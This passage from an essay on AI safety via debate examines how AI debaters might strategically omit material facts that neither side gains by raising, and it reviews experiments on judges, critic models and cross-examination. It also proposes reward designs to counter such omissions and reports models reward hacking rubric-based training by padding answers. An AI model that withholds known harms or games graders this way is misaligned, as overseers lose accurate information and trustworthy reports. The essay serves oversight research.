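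However, a judge can be too suspicious. Suppose that 20% of such pairs of plans would destroy a fishery. When the plans are harmless, the debaters can prove it with probability k, and they do so whenever they can. When the plans are harmful, they say nothing. After a silence, the probability of harm is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − k)).

If k, the chance that the debaters could have proved a harmless plan harmless, is 50%, the probability of harm given their silence is 33%. A judge who rejected both plans because of the silence would then be rejecting a harmless plan two times out of three. Doing nothing is better than plan A only if the probability of harm is above 75%. That requires k to be above about 92%, so the judge must be nearly certain that the debaters would have shown the plan was harmless if it were.

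Debaters have a harder time answering all of a judge's suspicions in a short debate. If the judge is suspicious about twenty subjects and each debater has five statements, the debaters can't show that their plans are sound on all twenty, so the judge can infer little about what they know from their silence on most subjects.

A judge who has never thought about a consideration, such as fisheries, can't be suspicious when debaters don't mention it.

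### Out of sight, out of mind

In principle, a judge could reserve some probability for considerations the debaters haven't mentioned. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. Risk analysts draw these trees for technologies too new to have much of an accident record, such as nuclear power in the 1970s. The tree in this experiment showed reasons a car might fail to start.

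*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment again. Three groups of college students estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. One group saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". The other two groups each saw a tree with only three of the named branches and "All Other Problems". One of these trees left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The other left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. All three groups read in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

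Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "All Other Problems" and a combined 39% under the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. On the tree without those three branches, "All Other Problems" should therefore have received 46.8%, but it only doubled, to roughly 16%. The remaining 31 percentage points or so went to the branches that were still visible.

| Branches | Full tree | Shorter tree, with full allowance for the gap | Shorter tree, actual estimates |
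|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53% | 53% | about 84% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 47% | about 16% |

The students moved only about a fifth of the missing causes' share to the category meant for them, even though the instructions had just said that the list might be incomplete. A general warning that debaters sometimes leave things out may therefore do little to help a judge who can't think of an example.

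In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail overall. A principal who reads an incomplete list of a plan's drawbacks may make both mistakes, giving the listed drawbacks too large a share of the total risk and underestimating the total.

Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They surely knew that cars have ignition systems, so a judge can know about a consideration and still not notice that it is missing.

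Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three possible explanations:

- Availability: people judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily, and a missing branch gives them no reminder.
- Ambiguity: people may disagree about where a cause belongs, so they may count some causes from a missing branch under one that remains.
- Credibility: people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

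To separate these explanations, the researchers varied how credible the cover story was, had people come up with causes, and separately studied how people sorted causes into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to likelihood estimates and that ambiguity can add to it.

The credibility explanation matters for debate because trusting the list can be sensible. If a neutral engineer draws up a list of causes, the missing ones are probably minor. A judge has no such reason to trust two debaters who are each trying to win, but may still assume that if one left out something important, the other would have mentioned it. That reasoning is sound for the damp cellar but not for the bypass, and a judge who has often seen debaters expose each other may be especially likely to make the mistake.

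Slovic and colleagues also found signs that people don't correct for selective reporting. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but two American newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. People who estimated the frequency of 41 causes of death made similar errors. For instance, they thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which actually killed about 11 times as many. The correlation between their estimates and the number of deaths reported in the newspapers was about 0.70, and it rose to 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers after the researchers controlled for the true figures. The researchers cautioned that public opinion may also influence what newspapers report.

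If newspapers shape these estimates, their readers resemble the judge in Kovařík and Carey's model, who treats the revealed facts as if they had come up by chance. Slovic and colleagues add that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Scientists who raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research soon regretted it, as public debate turned to increasingly frightening scenarios. Judges may therefore give too much weight to considerations raised in a debate and almost none to those left out.

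### Debates about scientific claims

Nobody challenged the list that the fault-tree participants read, but in a debate, an opponent can point out some of the omissions. Experiments on debate measure whether this helps judges reach the right answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 machine learning conference, reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. One pair concerned US policy in the 1970s towards supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence, then chose again after a debate or another procedure. About half began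 with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

In the main experiment, people chose between two statements. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. In another experiment, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

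Debate improved the accuracy of AI judges much less consistently. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% accuracy before the debates to 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mistaken general belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debates and 8% afterwards.

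The researchers suggest that debate may help most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. Many of the AI judges probably already knew the relevant facts from their training data, so the debates had little to add. This would make debate most useful to people who depend on it for information, who are also the least able to notice what the debaters leave out.

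The debaters had no source text and argued from what they already knew, so nobody can compare the debates with a complete set of available facts. Each side was also limited to 300 words and to one line of argument that fitted its assigned position, so it could not freely raise points that complicated its case.

One of the five experiments tested whether people had learned something beyond the disputed statement. After a debate about 1970s policy, for example, a participant might get a question about a supersonic aircraft's accident in 2000. Accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, close to the figure for the debated ones, but there were too few participants to rule out guessing. This test is fairly close to Kovařík and Carey's idea of testing a debate by giving its audience an exam. However, the researchers chose questions where a correct general belief points to the right answer. People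 could do well by learning that supersonic airliners existed, without hearing any facts about the accident.

Several judges might bring more knowledge to a debate than one. In a vote that weighted people's separate answers by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

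In groups of seven different AI judges, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, but it fell slightly in groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The judges in the mixed groups differed in both model and assigned personal background, so it isn't clear which difference helped. In groups of three copies that had to agree, a judge in the minority changed its answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. A lone judge who notices that something is missing might give in just as easily, although the experiment didn't test this.

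### Debates with sources the judge hasn't read

Omissions are easier to study when the debaters have documents that the judge has not read. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 human judges had not read the stories. Each read one of 68 debates and decided who was guilty.

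Both debaters could read the whole story, and the rules forbade inventing facts. But the researchers had an AI model plan in advance which evidence each side would use. Each debater opened with facts selected to favour its case, and neither could introduce new evidence in its closing statement. A debater may therefore have omitted a clue because of the plan rather than by its own choice.

The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary attempts at manipulation might have less effect. They didn't compare each human judge's accuracy before and after a debate, because the judges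 had no basis for a verdict before reading one.

Only 30% of the judges correctly identified which side the researchers had rewritten. Of those who did, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing a problem thus seems to make people more cautious, but here the problems were jargon and fallacies that judges could see in the text. An omission adds no words that might make a judge suspicious.

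Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If the first speaker decides what the debate is about, subjects it avoids may be less likely to come up later. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were easier than the other two.

Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. A debater with a weak case would have reason to avoid such evidence and talk about motives instead. The researchers published all 68 debates, so anyone could count the clues from the four stories that never came up.

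In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave debaters reference sources to cite on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for three rounds, and the judge could question either one in every round. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

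In the sessions with one adviser, judges heard only half of the evidence. In 140 of these sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Half of these judges had changed their minds by the end, even though they could ask the adviser questions. In the debates, only 12% to 20% of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it, depending on how confident they had been. Judges thus made too little allowance for arguments they hadn't heard, and adding a second debater to present those arguments largely solved the problem.

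The debaters often cited evidence against the other side. Two AI models that classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts agreed that debaters used conflicting evidence on about two thirds of the claims, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers. But the omissions in this experiment were ones that an opponent had reason to expose, so it doesn't show what would happen if neither side wanted to mention a fact.

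Judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had heard enough. It matched their accuracy better after debates than after sessions with one adviser, but judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Someone who has watched two sides argue may feel that the subject has been fully covered, even if both sides avoided part of it.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, all of which were more accurate after debates than after sessions with a single adviser. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 19 percentage points. The AI judges of the supersonic aircraft debates, where the debaters had no sources, showed no such clear benefit. This contrast is consistent with debate helping by supplying information, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

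### Earlier experiments

Older results fit this idea too. According to the 2026 study of 100 claims, debate did not help in early experiments, published in 2022, in which people answered questions about a long text after reading one or two short rounds of argument. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker AI judges in this setting, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues report that people judging these debates were up to 88% accurate. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had all the information the debaters had, they did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering the question directly.

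Hiding a text from the judge lets researchers ask how much of it reaches the judge, but the accuracy figures don't measure this. A judge might answer a question about a 5,000-word story correctly after one debater quotes a single decisive sentence, and know nothing else about the story. If the judge answers incorrectly, the debaters may never have mentioned the decisive sentence, or the judge may have read it and not believed it. Michael and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know.

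The three more recent studies report verdicts, changes of mind, confidence and persuasion techniques, but not which relevant facts the debaters left out. Their debaters followed written instructions and had not been trained to win these debates, so any omission that training would teach could not have appeared. The detective study did not examine whether training would lead models to discover the manipulative styles on their own, and whether it would lead them to discover strategic omission is also an open question.

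### Planting a fact that neither side wants

An experimenter could measure shared silence directly by planting a material fact that neither debater gains by raising, then counting how often it comes up. The flood defence debate would work well:

1. Give both debaters the same 20 documents about plans A and B. One document states that either plan would destroy the fishery.
2. Show the documents to a separate group of people, with and without that statement, and let them choose between plan A, plan B and doing nothing. The fact is suitable if it leads many people to prefer doing nothing but doesn't change how they rank the two plans.
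3. Ask the model for a neutral summary of the documents, to check that it has noticed the fishery.
4. Run the debates and record whether either debater says that the plans would destroy the fishery. A vague reference to "environmental effects" should not count.
5. After each debate, ask the judge what each plan would do to the fishery. This shows whether a debater that mentioned the harm also got it across.

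The experiment needs the neutral summary to check whether debaters leave out the fishery because they don't know about it. If the summary mentions the fishery 95% of the time and the debates mention it 20% of the time, the debaters' ignorance can't explain most of the difference. Lack of space might, because a summary can be longer than a debate. The experimenter should give the summary the same word limit as the debaters and repeat some debates with twice as many statements. If the fishery then comes up in 60% of debates, the debaters had mostly been using their limited statements on more useful points. If it still comes up in 20%, more space alone isn't enough to make them mention it.

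Varying who bears the harm and how the judge may respond would test the incentives separately. The predictions below assume a judge who doesn't count a debater's silence against that debater's side.

| Version of the debate | Who gains by raising the fishery | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Only plan A destroys the fishery | The debater for B | It comes up in most debates |
| Both plans destroy it, and the judge must pick one | Neither debater | It comes up only out of habit or by chance |
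| Both destroy it, and "neither" pays each debater half a win | The debater that is behind | It comes up more often in uneven contests |
| Both destroy it, and "neither" pays both nothing | Neither debater, and both lose if it comes up | It almost never comes up |

The debate in which only plan A destroys the fishery is an important control. If the debaters rarely mentioned the harm even there, they would be poor at finding or using evidence, and their failure to mention it in the other versions would be weak evidence about incentives.

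Models that have not been trained to debate may mention the fishery only because they usually try to be helpful. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test at several points during debate training. If the fishery came up in 70% of debates at the start and 20% at the end, while the debaters still mentioned it in neutral summaries, training would have taught them to leave out something they knew. If the rate stayed at 70%, the habit of being helpful would have survived training, and the theoretical danger might matter less in practice.

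The test needs only a moderate number of debates. With 100 debates and a rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. An experimenter would need about 300 debates in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%. Models may be unusually willing or unwilling to talk about the environment, so a better test would not rely on the fishery alone. It would cover many decisions, with planted facts about harms to health, money, privacy and so on.

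Detective stories could provide a second version with little extra work. In the existing debates, one of the two accused suspects is always guilty. An experimenter could instead have the debaters accuse two innocent suspects while a clue in the story points to a third person. That clue would weaken both accusations equally, so a debater who only wants to win would have no reason to mention it. The judge would choose between the two suspects and then name anyone else who should be investigated.

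Researchers can use the same debates to measure how judges respond when debaters leave out a fact. After the verdict, each judge could estimate the chance that some fact nobody mentioned would change the decision, much as the fault-tree participants estimated "All Other Problems". Half the judges would read debates based on documents that include the fishery, and half would read debates based on documents that don't. None of the debates would mention it. If both groups give the same estimate, the judges have not inferred anything from the fishery not being mentioned.

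Some judges could also see the titles of the 20 documents, including "Survey of the river fishery". They would then know about a subject that both debaters had avoided, which is when unravelling could work. Other judges could learn after every debate what the debaters had left out. Jin and colleagues' result suggests that this repeated feedback might make people more suspicious of silence, and running the same comparison with AI judges would show whether they become more suspicious too.

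## Rewarding debaters for completeness

Rewarding somebody for finding a particular gap is a better way to get fuller debates than the simplest approach, which is to tell the judge to prefer the more thorough debater. People who overlook missing branches on a fault tree will probably overlook missing considerations in a debate too, so that instruction would mostly reward debaters for seeming thorough.

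### Debating whether a list is complete

One option is to hold a separate debate about the list of considerations itself. For the flood defence decision, it could work like this:

1. Alice submits a list of considerations that bear on the town's choice.
2. Bob names a material consideration that is missing from it.
3. Alice either accepts the addition or replies that it is immaterial or that her list already covers it.
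4. If Alice objects, the judge rules on her reply. Bob wins if the addition stands, and Alice wins if it doesn't.

When Alice submits a list, she is claiming that nothing material is missing, which gives Bob a statement to refute. He wins by naming the fishery she left out, regardless of which plan is better, and the game is still constant-sum.

This resembles rules that researchers at OpenAI developed with human debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) had the judge decide whether a claim plus an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. A debater who concedes an objection adds it to their own argument. A judge can apply the same test to a list by asking whether it is more helpful with the fishery than without it.

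One of this design's weaknesses is that Bob needs only one missing item to win. If Alice has left out five, he will name the one most likely to convince the judge, and the town won't hear about the other four. The designer can fix this by rewarding Bob for every accepted addition instead of ending the debate at the first.

Bob also has nothing to lose by naming something trivial, because he loses anyway if he says nothing. Barnes and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their own rules, where a debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection that is more than 10% likely to succeed. Suppose the judge mistakenly accepts 5% of trivial additions. Bob then beats a complete list 5% of the time with one attempt and about 40% of the time with ten, so the rules need to either limit his attempts or penalize failed ones.

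Alice may list "environmental effects" and then claim that this covers the fishery. The judge can test that claim by asking whether someone who had read only the list would know that both plans destroy the fishery.

Alice's safest strategy, however, is to list everything she can think of.

### Charging for each item

The designer can discourage padding by charging Alice for each item. Suppose she loses 1 point for every missing item that Bob names and the judge finds material, and 0.1 points for every item on her list. Let p be the probability that Bob would name a certain item if she left it out and that the judge would then find it material. Leaving the item out costs her p points on average, and listing it costs 0.1, so she lists it if p is above 10%. In general, with a price c per item and a penalty L per omission, she lists an item if

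p > c ÷ L.

The deduction for each listed consideration therefore determines the length of the list. Suppose Alice knows of twelve considerations, for which p is 90%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 30%, 20%, 15%, 8%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 1%, and the penalty for an omission is 1 point.

| Price per item | Items Alice lists | Average number of successful challenges by Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 0.22 |
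| 0.05 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 11 | 0.01 |

Cutting the price from 0.10 to 0.05 adds two items to the list and prevents about one successful challenge in every seven debates.

The probability p depends on both how likely Bob is to find an omitted item and how likely the judge is to find it material. If the threshold is 10% and Bob would find only half of the missing items, Alice lists an item only when the judge is more than 20% likely to find it material. If Bob would almost never find a particular harm, she leaves it out however serious it is. A short list may therefore mean either that there is little to say or that Bob is bad at finding omissions.

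If nobody receives the charge, every listed item reduces the debaters' combined reward. Two copies of a model that take turns as Alice and Bob could then both do better, over many debates, by submitting empty lists and never challenging them. Crediting the charge to Bob keeps their combined reward constant and removes this incentive.

Charging debaters for each item they report means losing some information, even when the debaters are real opponents. Emons and Fluet, in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, modelled parties who try to influence a decision by disclosing facts selectively and who have to pay to report them. These parties typically never reveal everything. A designer who charges for items accepts this loss in return for a list that a person can read.

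Penalizing every omission equally works poorly when harms differ greatly in size. Suppose Alice knows of a report that a flood wall could collapse onto a school, and there is a 2% chance that Bob would discover it and the judge would take it seriously. Since 2% is below the 10% threshold, Alice leaves the report out, just as she would leave out a parking dispute with the same chance. If the penalty is multiplied by a severity weight of 10, she loses 0.2 points on average by omitting the report and still loses 0.1 by listing it, so she lists it.

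One possible weight is how much worse off the principal would be after choosing without the information. If the fishery is worth 4, a town that doesn't know about it builds plan A and ends up with 6 instead of 7, so the weight is 1. If the fishery is worth 400, the town ends up with −390 instead of 7, so the weight is 397. Alice therefore has more reason to list a bigger harm. For a harm that may never happen, the designer can use the expected loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 20,000 then counts as a loss of 20, five times the loss of a fishery worth 4.

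Severity weights can lead Alice to pad her list again, this time with remote disasters. With a weight of 1,000, she will list any catastrophe that has more than a 0.01% chance of incurring the penalty if she omits it. Such a list could lead the town to overestimate remote dangers. It would help to make Alice state a probability for each harm and let Bob challenge her if she exaggerates.

### Paying an outside critic

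A town may still want a debate about which plan is better. It can hold one and add a critic, a third AI system that reads the debate and proposes missing considerations. Suppose the critic earns 1 point for each addition the judge accepts and loses f points for each one the judge rejects. It gains by proposing an item if the chance of acceptance is above

f ÷ (1 + f).

With f at 0.25, this threshold is 20%. With no charge for rejected items, the critic would propose everything it could think of.

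The critic earns the same reward for mentioning the fishery whichever plan is ahead. If a "neither" verdict is scored as a draw, a debater has much less reason to mention the fishery when the contest is close.

The critic should preferably be a different model from the debaters, with no stake in any of the options. A copy of the debaters would share their gaps in knowledge and any unwanted aims. Even a model from another company may have some of the same gaps if it learned from similar text.

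The critic's reward can also change what the debaters do. Suppose each debater loses half a point whenever the judge accepts an addition, and the critic has a 60% chance of finding the fishery. By mentioning it first, a debater avoids losing 0.3 points on average, so both have a reason to raise a harm that their plans share. But if the critic raises it, both debaters gain by persuading the judge that it is immaterial. The critic therefore needs a chance to reply.

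Somebody also has to decide which additions deserve a reward. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses two tests for the comments that a weak model makes on a stronger model's answers. A comment passes if the stronger model's revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful as guidance. The second test is needed because an answer can improve for reasons unrelated to the comment. The first test can't be used for a list of tradeoffs, because the town's choice has no correct answer.

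A critic rewarded for each accepted addition learns which of its comments were useful much sooner than one rewarded for the quality of the final decision. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried something similar to the second approach with a small language model, rewarding a critic according to how another model's answers changed after its comments. The researchers began with versions of this indirect reward, and none produced a satisfactory critic. In the flood example, a reward based on the final decision would be even less direct, since the town may not know for decades whether it chose well.

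### Questioning a copy of the debater

Cross-examination uses the fact that an AI system can be copied. Barnes and colleagues developed it while studying debates between people about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. Dishonest debaters often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. They also exploited ambiguity, for example by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one step of an argument and only the ice in another, and switching whenever someone challenged a step.

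Under the new rule, a debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a particular statement. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adapt its answers to later challenges. If several copies give conflicting answers, the questioner can show the conflict to the judge. If they all say that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the questioner knows which step to attack. The questioner can repeat a question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues designed rules that approximate this for human debaters. They found the method promising in several practical examples.

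To look for omissions, the judge could ask a copy that has no side to defend and has not seen the debate, "What else could change someone's mind about building either plan?" If a copy mentions the fishery in 20% of its answers, ten separate copies have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once. If the rate is only 1%, the chance is about 10% with ten copies and 63% with a hundred. The judge can feasibly ask a hundred copies of an AI system, which would be impossible with a human witness.

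The questions can be more specific without giving away the answer. A judge who hasn't thought of fish can still ask who would be worse off under both plans, or what harm both plans would cause that doing nothing would avoid. Neither debater gains by asking about shared harms, so the rules should leave these questions to the judge or an outside critic.

Cross-examination works well if a model omits the fishery only because it is trying to win a particular debate. It can't expose a model that omits the fishery in every context, since the copies' answers will agree with each other and with what the model said in the debate. A model that doesn't know about the fishery would give the same answers.

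Evasive answers are also harder to punish when the aim is to find omissions. Barnes and colleagues hoped that a debater that refused to take a position on a claim would be unable to use it later, because the opponent could show the judge the refusal. This puts pressure on debaters that need the claim, but a debater that wants to keep the fishery out of the debate never needs to make a claim about it, so it loses nothing by being vague.

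Training may also teach the copies to stay silent. If debaters get no reward for a "neither" verdict, any answer that reveals a shared harm lowers the reward for both, and the model learns to avoid such answers whoever asks. The designer could score these answers separately, rewarding the copy for each material item it reveals. Barnes and colleagues had a more general worry about training. They thought their rules created a game with no equilibrium, because the rules reward a debater for being unpredictable to the copy on the other side while agreeing with the copies on its own side.

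Some evidence also suggests that models don't state every flaw they can detect. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, OpenAI researchers Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model chose better answers by directly judging whether they had flaws or by writing out criticisms. Direct judgement generally worked better, with no clear sign that the gap was smaller for larger models. The researchers concluded that a model may have relevant knowledge that it can't or doesn't put into words, even if it isn't hiding anything. It may therefore help to ask a copy how likely a list is to be incomplete, as well as what it leaves out. A high probability gives the town a reason to keep looking, even if the copy can't name anything missing.

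### Whether anyone looks for the fact

Questioning can't reveal a fact that no debater has looked for. Before a debate about flood defences, an AI system might have to search thousands of documents or run its own simulations. Its reward affects what it looks for and how hard it looks.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an influential explanation of why opposed investigators can help. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarise the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*. Decisions are easier to verify than information, so an employer often has to reward investigators based on the decision it makes. A single investigator then has little reason to look for evidence on both sides, because two conflicting findings cancel out and lead to the same decision as no findings.

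For example, suppose a town can spend its flood money on the north bank, the south bank or equally on both. A search for evidence for either bank succeeds 60% of the time. If there is evidence for only one bank, that bank gets all the money. Otherwise the town divides it equally. The town pays an investigator only if one bank gets everything.

- An investigator who searches on behalf of one bank has a 60% chance of being paid.
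- One who searches on behalf of both is paid only if exactly one search succeeds, which has a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%.

The second search would give the town useful information, but it would make the investigator less likely to be paid. The town could instead hire one advocate for each bank and pay each only if its own bank gets all the money. An advocate then has a 24% chance of payment if both search, and no chance if it doesn't search. If a search costs 1, a payment of just over 4.2 is enough to make both search.

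This fits AI debate closely, because a debater's reward also depends on the verdict rather than on the information it supplies. Opposed advocates may be useful even when the employer can pay for information directly. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to such contracts and finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Beniers and colleagues added the question of timing. If both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other may have too little to gain from continuing unless it is also paid when the money is divided. If they search one after the other, the employer can base the second advocate's reward on what the first one found. Searching in turn costs less, but the decision takes longer or rests on less searching. Letting Bob see Alice's list before he searches for omissions uses the same idea.

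Advocates still conceal evidence they find by accident. An advocate looking for reasons to protect the north bank may discover that the ground there is too soft for a wall. The advocate has no reason to say so, and the other advocate may not find out.

The theory is more worrying for harms that both sides' proposals share. In the model by Beniers and colleagues, searching is costly, so advocates look only for information they want to supply and have nothing to conceal. In the debate between two flood plans, neither debater would pay for a survey of the river, because neither could use the result. Under cross-examination, both would truthfully say they know of no harm to the fishery. An exploration guarantee for the arguments they make wouldn't help, because searching for the harm would not raise their reward. The town needs a third advocate that is rewarded for finding reasons to reject both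 plans.

### What critics find and what they invent

Critic models write comments pointing out problems in other systems' answers. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries, and showed some of them eight criticisms from an AI model. The people who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The largest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints that a summary had left something out, though people also found a greater number of serious flaws.

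In one part of the experiment, some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had included deliberately. People found this flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% of the time without it. Of all the criticisms people made, 71% were judged valid with help and 73% without. So the critic's suggestions helped people find more real problems without making their criticisms noticeably less reliable.

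McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) examined the tradeoff more closely in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, then rated criticisms of it. They scored whether a criticism left out any clear and severe problem separately from whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Longer criticisms were more complete but also contained more trivial and invented problems.

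To control this, the system generated 28 criticisms of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

quality score + m × number of points raised.

The number m works like the penalty for each item on Alice's list, but with the opposite sign. Raising m favours longer criticisms, which miss fewer problems but contain more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues could choose a balance without retraining the model, but they didn't know which balance was best. For a principal, that depends on how much harm a missed consideration would do, compared with the time spent reading and checking a false one.

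Human reviewers who edited the model's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments but added them less often. This suggests that a person who checks an AI system's list of considerations will be better at removing bad items than at adding missing ones.

The planted bugs also mattered for training, since critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse. This was probably because people agreed less about which criticism was better when they had no known bug to look for. Developers could use the same method for considerations by deleting an item from a good list and rewarding a critic for restoring it. The critic might not learn to find items nobody has thought of, but there is some evidence that critics can generalise beyond their training. CriticGPT was trained mostly on code, yet when people used its criticism to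 review answers to other kinds of questions, they found a serious problem in 24% of the answers that a first reviewer had called flawless.

Reward weights can also move a critic along this tradeoff during training. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026), a critic judged whether answers to math problems were correct. When it earned 0.8 points for correctly rejecting an answer and 0.6 for correctly approving one, its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are correct) rose and its recall (the share of true cases that it finds) fell. Another set of weights had the opposite effect.

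### Rewards for covering a checklist

More recent work has trained models on a reward close to coverage. For each question, a rubric lists what a good answer should contain, with a weight for each criterion. An AI grader checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. The answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In one comparison reported in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a grader using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on including things, so the model learned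 to write longer answers with more claims. It could also satisfy safety criteria by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

The graders made mistakes that matter for any debate about a list. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the graders' decisions against three stronger models. In the medical training with a weak grader, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly awarded credits at first and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Of the 53,447 mistaken credits they classified, about 21% went to answers that were only on the same broad topic as the criterion. In another 18%, the grader inferred a claim that was not in the answer. A judge who makes these mistakes would accept Alice's claim that "environmental effects" covers the fishery.

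Adding up points can also hide a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical answer that did not tell the user to call 911 until 2,165 characters in. Training had raised the model's coverage of the rubric but made its answers less appropriate, as judged by criteria that doctors had written. The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. Grouping the same criteria recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Severity weights alone may therefore not be enough for a list of tradeoffs, since many easy items can still make up for one grave omission. A safer rule would give a list no credit if it leaves out a harm above a certain size.

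*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries another remedy, which is to score each answer on a random part of the rubric so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address padding by rewarding precision as well as coverage. They divide an answer into sentences and count the share that are both correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it have to share, so repeating a point gains nothing. With P for precision and R for recall, which here means coverage of the rubric, the reward is

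(1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R).

A β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. Suppose there are ten material considerations. One debater lists ten items, of which eight are material, and another lists a hundred, of which nine are. On coverage alone, the shorter list scores 0.8 and the longer one 0.9. With β at 1, the shorter list scores 0.8 and the longer one 0.16. Even with β at 2, the longer list scores only 0.32.

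In the experiments, this reward produced about the same coverage as the standard one, with answers less than half as long. On medical questions, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a model trained on coverage alone.

However, this reward counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to satisfy a criterion in the rubric. If the person who wrote the rubric didn't think of the fishery, mentioning it earns no coverage and lowers precision. The model therefore learns to leave out the kind of fact that the principal most needs help with. A debate about completeness avoids this problem because Bob can name something that isn't in the rubric, as long as the judge accepts it as material.

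### Who decides what is material

Each of these designs requires someone to decide whether an item is material, because Alice's penalty, Bob's victory and the critic's reward all depend on that decision.

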